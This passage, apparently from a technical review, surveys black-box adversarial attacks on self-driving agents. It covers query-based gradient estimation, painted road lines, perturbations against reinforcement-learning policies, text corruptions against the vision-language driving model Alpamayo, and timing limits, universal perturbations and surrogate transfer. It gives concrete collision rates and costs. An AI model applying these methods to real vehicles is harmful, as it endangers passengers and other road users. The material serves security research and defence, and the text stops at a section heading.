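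An attack can succeed with estimates of this quality. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step against Inception-v3, which gives a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient, and still made the network output a wrong class of their choice for 99.2% of images. The median number of queries was 11,550, about 1/46 of the number needed to estimate a single full gradient by finite differences.

This is because errors in different steps point in different directions and partly cancel. A median attack took about 230 steps and so tried about 5,750 directions. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, these directions would together give a cosine of about 0.15. The attack also needs only enough movement to change the class. The formula is a better guide to how the number of queries grows with image size than to whether an attack will work. Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical guarantee doesn't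 show whether an attack will work either, since it bounds the length of the estimate and not its angle.

### Keeping whatever helps

SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), does not estimate the gradient. The attacker picks a direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, such as single pixel values or wave patterns of different frequencies. If adding a small step in that direction lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the step, and moves on to another direction if that fails too. Each direction takes one or two queries.

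Because the steps are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, so after T steps of size s the perturbation satisfies ‖δ‖₂² ≤ T·s² (*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). The attacker can therefore control the perturbation's size through the number of steps. The method should carry over to driving agents because it suits any model that returns a continuous score, such as a steering value.

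SimBA, like NES, needs more queries as the input dimension d grows. If all the weights in the linear example are equal in magnitude, T accepted single-pixel steps produce a perturbation whose cosine with the gradient is √(T/d), the same relation as for NES. The cosine is higher when the weights are unequal and the chosen directions happen to include those with large weights.

Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021) found that SimBA converged slowly, and in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* they present M-SimBA, a variant aimed at driving. M-SimBA raises the probability of the most probable wrong class instead of lowering the probability of the right one. They tested it on 43 types of German traffic signs and report that it needed fewer iterations than SimBA, but they give the results as graphs without query counts.

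The target was a two-layer network that classifies cropped pictures of signs, not a driving agent. It was 96% accurate on unaltered pictures, and the attacker could see its confidence in every class. The result is now of historical interest and may not extend to current agents. Yan and Yin cite studies in which the classic score-based attacks had difficulty with more robust architectures, including vision Transformers.

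### When only the decision is visible

Ilyas and colleagues also tested attacks that use less of the classifier's output. The median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624 when they could see only the top class and its score, and to 2.7 million when they could see only the label. In the label-only case, 90% of the attacks succeeded.

A small change to the image usually leaves the label the same, so finite differences are zero almost everywhere. Ilyas and colleagues instead added random noise to the image 50 times and used the number of times the target label remained as a score. They estimated the gradient of this score with NES, so each measurement in the NES formula required 50 queries.

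Other decision-based attacks work along the boundary between two decisions. Boundary Attack starts with a perturbation large enough to make the model wrong, then shrinks it while keeping the model wrong. HopSkipJumpAttack uses yes-or-no answers near the boundary to estimate which way the boundary faces. QEBA makes the same kind of estimate in a lower-dimensional space. RayS replaces the estimate with a search over discrete choices, which reduces the number of queries.

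Yan and Yin consider decision-based attacks applicable to intelligent vehicles because real systems often hide their confidence scores. This reasoning only partly applies to driving agents, since a steering angle gives an attacker more information than a label does. The decision-based setting fits an agent that picks from a short list of actions, such as "change lane to the left", or an attacker who can see only whether the car braked.

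### A few painted lines instead of every pixel

An attacker needs fewer queries when there are fewer values to set. With ZOO's 3,072 values, a gradient estimate from 20 random directions has a cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.012, but the 0.08 is measured only against the part of the true gradient that coarse noise can represent.

Boloor and colleagues attack the agent with painted lines. A single line has two parameters, position and rotation. Two parallel lines have a third, the gap between them, and two independent lines have four. Each query is a complete simulated drive past the lines, lasting 20 to 40 seconds.

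Even four parameters are too many for an exhaustive search at that price. Trying every combination on a grid would take 375 drives for one line, 1,440 for two parallel lines and 12,960 for two independent ones. (Boloor and colleagues put the last search at around 45 days, but at 20 to 40 seconds per drive it comes to between three and six.)

They used Bayesian optimisation instead. This method fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the drives so far. For any untried pattern δ, the model predicts a score and how uncertain that prediction is. The next drive tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best score y* found so far:

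> u(δ) = E[ max(0, f(δ) − y*) ]

where f(δ) is the score that the drive would produce. A pattern can rank highly because the model predicts a good score or because the model knows little about that part of the space. Boloor and colleagues ran 400 random drives to tune the model and then 600 guided ones. In the same number of drives, this found more successful patterns than either random or grid search.

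The summed absolute difference in steering worked best of the three measures of success compared. On right turns, 95% of the drives guided by it ended in a collision, compared with 9.5% when the search maximised the plain sum of steering angles. The plain sum fails because the agent often corrects itself, and a swerve to the left and a correction to the right nearly cancel out. On straight roads, only 7.5% of drives ended in a collision even with the best measure, although 77% entered the opposite lane.

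Making the car follow a route the attacker chose was much harder. Boloor and colleagues counted a hijacking as successful only if the car took the wrong turn at a junction without any infraction. Success rates ranged from 0%, for turning the car left when it should go straight, to 26%, for sending it straight when it should turn right. These percentages are dated because the agent, which came with an early version of the simulator, CARLA 0.8.2, is far simpler than current agents. Searching over four numbers instead of 150,528 still reduces the attacker's work.

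### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also save queries by reusing a perturbation. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an agent in the driving simulator TORCS. The agent, which had learned by trial and error to maximise a reward, estimated a value for each available action. The attacker read these values and pushed the agent towards the worst action. The images were only 84 by 84 pixels, but finite differences took 14,112 queries per frame.

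The attack first reduces the number of queries by sampling pixels. Pixels with a large gradient tend to be next to each other, so the attack measures a random selection and then explores the neighbours of the influential ones. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), full finite differences cut the agent's reward over 500 frames from 571 to 12. Sampling cut it to 43 with about 3,500 queries per frame and to 221 with about 1,200.

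Pan and colleagues saved more queries by exploiting the similarity of consecutive frames. They averaged the estimated gradients of the first ten frames, computed one perturbation from the average, and added it to every later frame. The agent's reward fell to 9, compared with 582 under random noise. The attack took about 141,000 queries at the start of the drive and none afterwards.

The choice of frames also matters. Out of the first 60 frames, the 12 on which the agent's action values differed most are the moments when a wrong choice loses the most reward. A perturbation computed from those frames cut the reward to 30, while one from the 12 frames with the smallest differences cut it only to 303. Combining the high-difference frames with sampling cut the reward to 29 and took about 71,000 queries in total.

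Wu and colleagues found fixed perturbations far weaker than fresh ones, but here the fixed one did just as well. The larger budget may explain this, and so may the agent's short list of actions. With so few actions, the attacker only needs to push the agent consistently towards one bad action, rather than change a steering value as much as possible.

Pan and colleagues also used the sampled estimates to design a printed patch for a small toy robot that steers by camera. Placed directly in front of the robot, the patch succeeded from 50% of the viewing angles, compared with 55% for a patch computed from the true gradients. Estimating gradients from queries therefore made the attack only slightly less effective on this small network.

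*Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms* (Zhang, Azad and colleagues, 2023) attacks policies that receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of images. The attack estimates a gradient from random directions and follows its sign, much like NES, while a second loss term keeps the perturbation small. It assumes that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle and can alter any sensor value by up to 10%.

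Zhang, Azad and colleagues' attack cut the average reward from 311 to 108 for a policy that picks from five manoeuvres, and from 233 to 45 for one that sets acceleration and steering directly. The first policy kept about a third of its reward, although they describe the result as a fall to near zero. They allowed 100 iterations per time step, and most successful perturbations took fewer than 50. They don't state how many directions each iteration used, so the number of queries is unknown. They claim to be the first to use such attacks on reinforcement learning, but overlook Pan and colleagues' work. Adversarial training raised the first policy's reward under attack only from 108 to 111, and cut its reward without an attack from 311 to 149.

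There is less evidence of query-based attacks on LiDAR. Yan and Yin's table of physical attacks has three entries for LiDAR perception, and only one, by Sun and colleagues, is labelled black-box. That label covers any attack made without knowledge of the model, so the attack may not have used queries.

### Vision-language agents

Query-based attacks on complete driving agents are still rare. Most of the earlier attacks that Sahu and colleagues compared in 2026 are white-box. The clearest recent exception changes the text, not the camera images.

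*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. The attacker can change capitalization, scramble words or add stray characters in the text input, but can't insert new instructions. After each query, the attacker sees the written reasoning and the planned path.

The attack tries random corruptions until one works, up to 100 times. On recorded scenes, it worsened the planned path by more than a set threshold in 33.6% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5, taking about 19 and 21 queries on average. It takes far fewer queries than image attacks because the attacker doesn't estimate a gradient, the input is short, and any corruption that crosses the threshold counts as a success.

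Changing the reasoning was easier, with overall success rates of 84% and 42%, but often left the path almost unchanged. An attacker who can read the model's reasoning therefore can't rely on it to tell whether the car will drive differently.

In closed-loop tests, Teymoorianfard and colleagues applied one random corruption per step instead of searching for an effective one, since querying the model many times at each step would be unrealistic. The car deviated from its path in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. These rates are higher than on recorded scenes partly because a closed-loop attack counts as successful if the extra deviation is large enough over any sufficiently long stretch of the drive, which gives errors time to build up. The highest closed-loop success rate on reasoning was 62%. The abstract's wording suggests it was 89%, but that figure comes from recorded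 scenes.

The attack is also easy to weaken. A filter that lowercases the text, strips out symbols and corrects words against a small vocabulary cut the overall success rate on reasoning from 84% to 43%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues acknowledge that the filter wouldn't stop an attacker who adapts to it or one who alters the images.

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants attacked vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes seen through six cameras. The organisers' system returned only a final score, which combined the attack's success with the similarity of the images and the length of any added text. Because each query revealed very little, one entry tested its candidates on a local surrogate before submitting them.

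### What a driving agent reveals

The attacks on driving differ widely in what the attacker can read.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Probability of each type of sign | Not stated as a number |
| Pan and colleagues | Value of each action | 14,112 queries per frame, or about 1,200 to 6,100 with sampling |
| Zhang, Azad and colleagues | Action values, or acceleration and steering | Up to 100 iterations per time step |
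| Boloor and colleagues | Steering angles or the car's path | 1,000 simulated drives |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Planned path and written reasoning | Up to 100 queries per scene |

Someone standing by the road sees only a passing car's position, speed, brake lights and indicators, after the controllers and the car's inertia have smoothed the model's output. The steering values in the NES example differed by less than 0.0001, which nobody could detect from a car's movement. NES also compares the answers to two nearly identical images, but a moving car's camera never captures the same frame twice.

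Boloor and colleagues' search is the only method above that could in principle run on what a bystander sees. One of their measures, the distance between the car's path and its normal path, needs only the car's positions. It guided the search less well than steering angles did. On right turns, 24% of the drives guided by path distance ended in a collision, compared with 95% for steering angles. The attacker would also have to repaint the road and get the same car to drive past it a thousand times.

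Query-based attacks make more sense for an attacker who has a copy of the agent. Pan and colleagues justify their assumptions with the case of a company that ships an executable copy to customers or offers the agent as an online service. The attacker can then feed it the same frame thousands of times and read its outputs exactly. But an attacker who can extract the weights has no reason to use queries, since one backward pass gives the whole gradient. Queries are most useful against a model that the attacker can run but not read, for example because the manufacturer has encrypted the weights.

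Zeng and colleagues dismiss query-based attacks on driving agents because making so many queries takes too long for real-time driving. That objection applies to an attacker who searches during the drive, but much less to one who uses a copy of the agent to design a patch or a universal perturbation beforehand.

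## How long attacks take and how long a moving car allows

Both Zeng and colleagues and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that querying is impractical against a moving car. A short calculation tests this. Suppose a new camera frame arrives every T seconds and one query takes t seconds. An attacker who starts from the current frame and makes one query after another gets at most

> T / t

answers, rounded down, before the next frame arrives. At 20 frames per second, T is 50 milliseconds (ms).

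An attacker has time for one or two queries to a small network. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) require the steering network on their small research cars to respond within 33 ms, which would allow one query. In an excerpt from their logs, processing took 17 to 22 ms, which would allow two. For the small car in *RACF* (2026), sending the image, processing it and returning a command took about 49 ms in total, which allows one query.

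A large model may respond too slowly to leave any time for an attack. *Patronus* (2026) runs a compressed version of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 on a consumer graphics card that also runs the simulator. The median answer took 10.9 seconds, and a camera takes 218 frames in that time.

Query-based attacks need far more than one or two queries. A single NES step with 20 random directions takes 40 queries, or 0.8 seconds at 20 ms each. At that speed, the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues, with 11,550 queries, would take nearly four minutes. Teymoorianfard and colleagues needed only about 21 queries on average to change Alpamayo 1.5's path, but at the slower query speed in *Patronus*, those would also take nearly four minutes. A faster computer would shorten that, but not to 50 ms.

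Even T/t is too generous to the attacker, because the agent needs part of the frame interval for its own answer. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, subtract it:

> time available = 1 / (frame rate) − response time

At 20 frames per second, frames are 50 ms apart. If the agent takes 33 ms to respond, the attacker has 17 ms left, which is too short for even one query. This calculation assumes that the attacker has a separate copy of the agent to query between frames. An attacker who queries the agent in the moving car gets one answer per frame, however fast the network is.

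### Late perturbations and roads without a reset

White-box attackers face the same deadline. On a high-end graphics card, Zeng and colleagues measured about 0.5 seconds per frame for FGSM against SimLingo, 1.8 seconds for PGD and 6.7 seconds for their own method. A car at 30 km/h covers 15 metres in 1.8 seconds, so its camera view has changed by the time the PGD perturbation is ready.

The linear example from the white-box section shows how much this can matter. There, a perturbation that matched the sign of every weight shifted the steering by 0.24. Suppose that all the weights are equally large and that a share q of them has changed sign by the time the attacker adds the perturbation. Those pixels now push the steering the wrong way, so the shift falls to

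> 0.24 × (1 − 2q)

A perturbation tailored to one frame keeps half its effect on a later frame if a quarter of the weights have changed sign, and none if half have. A fixed pattern that uses only the pixels on which the two frames agree would still shift the steering by 0.12. A tailored perturbation that arrives late can therefore do worse than a general one prepared without seeing the frame.

It is less clear how fast the gradient changes on a real drive. It must have changed slowly in Pan and colleagues' racing simulator, where one fixed perturbation worked for a whole run, but fixed perturbations were much weaker against the steering network that Wu and colleagues attacked in 2021. An attacker can also try to predict a later frame and compute the perturbation for that frame, but an error in the prediction then has the same effect as a delay.

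A query-based search also has to try many versions of the same input, which is possible on a copy of the agent. On the car itself, each trial perturbation may change the steering, so the next trial starts from a different position. Tekgul and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker can't reset the environment or return to an earlier state. A failed attempt on a road may also make the car brake or alert someone, and the attacker may not get another chance.

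### A patch in view for 3.6 seconds

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used NES to design patches for roadside advertisements. They targeted three vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which describe the scene and recommend an action. In one simulated scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing. A patch on a bus shelter, visible from about 30 metres away, is meant to make the model recommend accelerating.

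At 30 km/h the car travels 8.33 metres per second, so the patch is in view for 30 m / 8.33 m/s = 3.6 seconds. In the second scenario, the patch is on a highway billboard and visible from 80 metres, but the car is driving at 85 km/h and passes it after 3.4 seconds.

The search for each patch ran for 150 steps. At each step it drew 20 random directions and tested two candidate patches per direction, one on either side of the current patch. That makes

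> 20 × 2 × 150 = 6,000 queries

If we assume each query takes half a second, the search lasts 50 minutes. The car would pass the patch after seven queries and travel 25 kilometres before the search ended. To fit 6,000 queries into 3.6 seconds, the model would have to answer each one in 0.6 ms.

The true number of queries may be five times the figure of about 6,000 that Fernandez and colleagues give. To make the patch robust, they averaged each candidate's loss over five views with random shifts in position, brightness and contrast. Each view is a different image, so the model must process each one separately. That gives about 30,000 model runs, or a little over four hours at half a second each. The figure of 6,000 is correct only if one "query" means one candidate patch with all five views.

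Neither number is large for such a search. A colour patch of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and the search tried 3,000 random directions in total. By the formula √(n/d) from the previous section, even a gradient estimate using all 3,000 would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with the true gradient. An attacker who needed a more precise estimate would have to search longer.

None of this weakens the attack as designed, because the attacker computes the patch beforehand on openly available models and then puts it up. The patches also kept most of their effect on models they weren't designed on. The 3.6 seconds limit only an attacker who wants to redesign the image on a digital billboard as the car approaches. Spreading the search over all 72 frames in that time wouldn't give this attacker enough queries, since even a small network that can process two per frame would allow only 144.

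### Gradient attacks on a small car

Nguyen and colleagues ran white-box attacks on the computers of two small cars, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, which drove at 1 to 2 metres per second. A ResNet-18 network took the lower half of the camera image and predicted a point on the road to steer towards. The design limits, which are not measured times, were 33 ms for the network and 100 ms from the camera to the motors.

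Each attack had ten runs, and each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The results come from the Yahboom, which has the faster computer. PGD used ten steps and ran only on every third frame to save time.

| | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Average steering deviation (0.018 without an attack) | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Increase in processing time | 24% | 3,360% |
| Drop in frame rate | 21% | 69% |

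FGSM came close to running in real time. PGD made processing take about 35 times as long, so a frame that normally took 20 ms would take 0.7 seconds, seven times the limit for the whole chain. The attack ran inside the car's control loop, so the car waited for each perturbation. This avoided late perturbations but delayed the car's commands. Nguyen and colleagues describe PGD as both a denial-of-service attack and an adversarial one.

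PGD's larger steering deviation is weak evidence that its search found better perturbations. The budget let each colour value change by up to 1 in the network's normalised units, or roughly 57 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is easy to see. FGSM changed every value by the full budget. PGD started with random noise within the budget and then took ten gradient steps of 0.01, which could move each value by at most another 0.1. The starting noise and the slower control loop may explain much of PGD's deviation. In separate tests, adding random noise to the images caused a deviation of 0.20, and delaying or dropping frames caused one of 0.07 to 0.08.

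Better hardware can make some gradient attacks fast enough to meet the deadline. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) attacks modular vehicles that share sensor data with each other. On a server graphics card, computing the false data took about 36 ms, compared with more than 70 ms for PGD-based methods. Only the 36 ms computation would fit between two frames at 20 frames per second.

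An attacker can try to make a driving agent miss its deadlines. *VidDoS* (2026) adds a precomputed pattern to every frame of a driving video, which makes a video-language model generate a much longer answer. The system can't start on a new request until it has finished the last one, so the delays accumulate. Because the pattern is prepared in advance, the attacker does almost no computing during the drive.

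### Doing the work beforehand

The simplest way to meet the deadline is to use a universal perturbation, which the attacker only has to add to each frame. Tekgul and colleagues timed this on agents that play Atari games. The tasks and networks are far simpler than those in driving, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison of computation times is unusually complete.

The attacker has the agent's weights, records one game and keeps only the frames on which the agent most strongly prefers some actions to others. The algorithm goes through these frames repeatedly. Whenever the agent still chooses its original action, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the choice, adds it to the perturbation and clips the result to the budget. It stops when the perturbation changes the action on 95% of the frames.

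For one agent playing Pong at 60 frames per second, the attacker had 16.3 ms per frame, with the agent's own response time subtracted.

| Attack | Before the game | During the game |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 36 s | 0.027 ms per use |
| Universal perturbation, identical for every frame the agent remembers | 138 s | 0.027 ms per use |
| FGSM, new each time | None | 1.3 ms per use |
| Gradients averaged over the first part of the game | None | 5.3 s, once |

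The universal perturbations used about 1/600 of the available time. With a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, they made an agent that had won every point lose nearly every point. The last attack in the table, the white-box version of Pan and colleagues' method, was so slow that the attacker would have to pause the game or let about 100 decisions pass, averaged over three agents.

FGSM met the deadline, but the attacker would also need to rewrite the agent's memory. The agent decides from its last four frames, and three of them are already in memory by the time FGSM has processed all four and computed a perturbation. The same problem should arise with any driving agent that stores past images. A universal perturbation avoids it because the attacker can alter each frame as it arrives.

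The approach was less efficient against two simulated walking robots, whose outputs are continuous, like a steering value. The attacks still took only about 0.03 ms online, but they needed a budget of at least 0.2 to work well. Tekgul and colleagues attribute this to the attacks lowering the agent's estimate of how well it was doing, which doesn't always change what it does.

An attacker can also compute part of a perturbation in advance. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker two time budgets, one before the image arrives and one after. A universal perturbation uses only the time before, while ordinary PGD uses only the time after. *ROOM* uses both. Beforehand, it computes perturbations for sample images and selects the one that correlates most strongly with the rest. When a new image arrives, PGD starts from that perturbation instead of random noise and stops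 when the time is up.

This made PGD up to 12 times faster on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs, the method succeeded 60% of the time at 16 images per second, or about 62 ms per image. That is close to the 50 ms an attacker might have against a driving agent. However, the attacker had the classifier's weights, and Guesmi and colleagues didn't test driving agents. An attack on a car could perhaps start each search from the previous frame's perturbation.

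### Attacking only some frames

Attackers can also perturb fewer frames. Sahu and colleagues' blur ruined TransFuser's driving score even when applied to only one frame in eleven. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) found a similar effect in software that uses camera images to map a space and locate the camera in it. The attack perturbed a frame whenever the previous one had taken longer than usual to process. In one test, this affected 39% of the frames and caused an average position error of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.63 metres when every frame was perturbed. Some of the damage appeared only well after the attacked frames, because the errors accumulated.

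Zeng and colleagues defend their slow method by suggesting that the attacker add a perturbed image only at critical moments, such as just before a junction. This reduces the number of perturbations needed, but each one still takes just as long to compute. If a perturbation takes 6.7 seconds and the car is driving at 30 km/h, the attacker would have to start from an image taken 56 metres before the junction. Attacking only at critical moments works for blur, which needs no search, and for patterns prepared in advance.

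An attacker can also train a policy beforehand that determines when and how to interfere. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses imitation learning to train a generator that computes each perturbation from the input received so far, with no search needed during the attack.

Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy against driving agents in CARLA. The attacker doesn't know how the agent works internally and learns from the effects of its interference. This shows how training can replace a search during the drive. The policy alters the agent's steering commands, not its camera images, so the attacker must already have access to the controls.

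In the test, a car travelling at 16 metres per second overtakes six slower ones. The attacking policy is rewarded for causing a side collision and penalised for interfering when the two cars are not roughly alongside each other. It learned this in about 60,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 100 minutes of simulated driving. With the largest budget, which let it change the steering command by up to 10% of its range per step, the attack cut the end-to-end agent's average driving reward from 346 to 55 and reliably made the agent hit the first car it was overtaking.

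The attacker completed those 60,000 interactions before the drive. During the drive, each attack decision takes one pass through the attacker's own network and no extra queries to the driving agent. A similar policy that perturbed images would have to output many more numbers per step, so the result doesn't show that it could be trained as quickly.

A physical patch needs no further computation once it is in place, and its limits come from how the car perceives it. In *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car approached a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it. How often the undefended car failed to stop depended mainly on its speed and much less on how many frames per second it processed.

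### Simulators that wait for the attacker

Most closed-loop tests can't show whether an attack is fast enough, because simulated time can stop. By default, the CARLA simulator runs as fast as it can and handles requests as they come in, according to the *Foundations* page of its documentation. In synchronous mode, it waits for the user's program before it advances. The documentation recommends this mode for testing driving agents because it makes results more predictable.

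*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) notes that the CARLA Leaderboard has used synchronous mode since its first version. According to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*, the Leaderboard calls the agent once per time step and uses the command it returns. For agents built on the Robot Operating System, it waits by default for a command with the current frame's timestamp. If an attacker spends ten minutes perturbing the image before the agent sees it, the simulated car doesn't move in that time.

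In their closed-loop tests, Zeng and colleagues perturbed one frame in ten, which at 20 frames per second means a new perturbation every half second. Each one took 6.7 seconds to compute, so the simulation must have run far slower than real time. Even PGD, at 1.8 seconds, couldn't have kept to that schedule on a road. The tests show how these perturbations affect SimLingo if they arrive on time. Pan and colleagues' results depend on the same condition, since their attack made about 141,000 queries on the first ten frames of a drive.

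Synchronous mode is not a problem for testing attacks that need little or no computing during the drive. Wong and colleagues finished their patches before the simulation started, and Sahu and colleagues' blur takes almost no time. Teymoorianfard and colleagues avoided the problem by applying one random corruption per step without searching.

Researchers who study slow driving agents have ways to account for the delay. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* measures how long the agent takes to answer and advances the simulated world by that much, while the car keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake settings. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead adds fixed delays of 50 to 200 ms. Attack studies could treat the attacker's computing time the same way, by letting the simulation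 run while the attacker computes and applying each perturbation to whichever frame is current when the computation finishes.

### Whether more hardware helps

An attacker could try to meet the deadline by running queries in parallel. Nguyen and colleagues note that a live attack can't process several frames as a batch, since each frame has to go to the car immediately. But an attacker can test many candidates for the same frame together. In Fernandez and colleagues' search, each step tests 40 candidates in five views each, and none of these 200 queries depends on another. With enough hardware to run them all at once, a step would take as long as a single query.

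The steps must still run in sequence, because each starts from the result of the last. At half a second per step, 150 steps take 75 seconds, about 20 times as long as the patch is in view. More parallel queries per step would give better gradient estimates and allow fewer steps. At the extreme, the attacker could measure the whole gradient by finite differences in the time one query takes, but this patch would require about 1.6 million simultaneous queries.

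All of this requires a copy of the target, since the car produces only one output per frame. Like other query-based methods, parallel queries mainly help an attacker who can run the copy but can't read its weights. That attacker could also run the search in advance and put up a patch.

A moving car allows one or two queries per frame at best, which is too few for a query-based search that starts from the current frame. On the hardware that Zeng and colleagues used, PGD is also too slow to run on every frame against a large agent. Universal perturbations, trained attacking policies and patches can be applied in time, and a single gradient step may be fast enough if the network is small. An attacker who prepares in advance can spend hours on the search, but has to guess what the car will see and which version of the agent will be driving it.

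## Transfer attacks built on a surrogate model

An attacker who has neither the target's weights nor a copy to query can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and use it against the target. This can work because models trained for similar tasks often respond to a perturbation in similar ways. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the strict form, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while computing the perturbation.

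Write π_s for the surrogate's policy and π_t for the target's. A transfer attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker obtains π_s.
2. The attacker searches for a δ within the budget that maximises L(π_s(x + δ)), using FGSM, PGD or a variant.
3. During the search, the attacker tries to keep δ from exploiting quirks that only the surrogate has.
4. The attacker adds δ to the target's input and hopes that L(π_t(x + δ)) is large too.

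### Where the surrogate comes from

The easiest surrogate to get is a public driving model. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tests whether a patch still works if the car runs a different version of the software from the one the attacker obtained. The patches came from one public version of TCP, a CARLA Leaderboard agent, and the targets were another version and a further-trained copy of it. The patches reached 100% on one of the study's two success measures, and on the other they did about as well as patches made with the target's weights.

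Both versions of TCP process the image with a ResNet-34 and differ mainly in the later layers that choose the action. Less closely related models make worse surrogates. *Off the Rails* (2026) made universal perturbations for each of four driving planners and tested them on the other three. They had some effect on planners from the same family and almost none on planners from a different family.

Attackers can also train a surrogate themselves. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) assumes the attacker can use the target's training environment. It tests surrogates trained with the same algorithm as the target and with a different one. Such a surrogate learns the same task but may drive differently from the target.

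An imitation surrogate learns to copy the target itself. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) sets out the procedure: imitate the target policy, attack the imitation, and apply the result to the target. In Pan and colleagues' version, the attacker records what the target observed and the value qᵢ it gave to each action, then chooses the surrogate's weights θ to

> minimise over θ: Σᵢ KL( softmax(qᵢ/τ) ‖ softmax(q̂ᵢ(θ)) )

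The softmax turns action values into probabilities, q̂ᵢ are the surrogate's action values, and KL measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the target's. A small τ puts more probability on the target's highest-valued action. In the TORCS driving simulator, FGSM perturbations computed on imitation surrogates did more damage than those computed on independently trained ones, whether or not the imitation had the target's architecture.

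Pan and colleagues' attacker can read the target's action values, but an attacker can also imitate a target from its behaviour alone. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a method that trains two networks against each other. One acts in the environment, and the other tries to distinguish its behaviour from the target's recorded behaviour.

A surrogate may not have to be very accurate for an attack to transfer. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) attacked a traffic-light controller, not a driving agent. Its surrogate had access to only one approach to the junction and predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate with full information. Perturbations computed on the weaker surrogate still transferred.

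A surrogate can learn from recordings of the target's ordinary driving, which yield 72,000 examples an hour at 20 frames per second. Each example must include both the camera image and the command that followed. A bystander has neither, but the car's owner might be able to record both. Even then, a surrogate that matches the target's outputs on ordinary frames may not match its gradients, because those frames rarely contain the kind of pattern an attack adds.

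The surrogate doesn't have to be a driving model. Many vision-language agents are built on an image encoder that someone else trained and published. The best known is CLIP, which converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, with similar embeddings for an image and a matching caption. An attacker can download CLIP and try to distort an image's embedding without knowing anything about the rest of the agent. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the patches by Fernandez and colleagues transferred especially well between driving models that share a CLIP-based encoder.

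### A learned copy of the road

A surrogate can also replace the scene. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) had the driving policy's weights but couldn't get gradients from the simulator, CARLA. It can render an object in a new colour, but it can't compute how each pixel of the camera image depends on that colour.

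They therefore trained a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model that learns a scene from photographs with known camera positions and can render it from new angles. They added smaller NeRFs of parked cars and fire hydrants, whose colours and positions θ the attack could change. One time step in this learned scene is

> oₜ = h(sₜ, θ), uₜ = π(oₜ), sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here h renders the camera image oₜ from the car's state sₜ, π turns the image into a command uₜ, and f moves the car. All three functions are differentiable, so the attack can adjust θ to maximise the car's total distance from its intended path over the drive. The gradient leaves out how the image changes when the car moves, which simplifies the calculation.

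After 50 optimisation steps, Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues put the altered objects back into CARLA. They also tested a flat pattern on a small remote-controlled car, first by adding it to the camera feed and then showing it on a monitor beside the track. The table gives the total distance from the path, averaged over five attacks in each test.

| Test | No attack | Attack in the learned scene | Same attack after transfer |
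|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Small car, pattern in camera feed | 48 | 157 | 248 |
| Small car, pattern on monitor | 48 | 157 | 76 |

In CARLA, the attacks kept between 28% and 45% of the extra deviation they had caused in the learned scene. Random colours and positions had much less effect. The monitor result is weak because the average rose by 28 but the standard deviation between attacks was 48. But the car left the track on some runs, which it never did with a random pattern.

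In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker also learns a model of how the agent and its environment behave. The attacker uses it to design an object that makes the car do something specific within a time window, such as park itself.

### Keeping the perturbation from fitting only the surrogate

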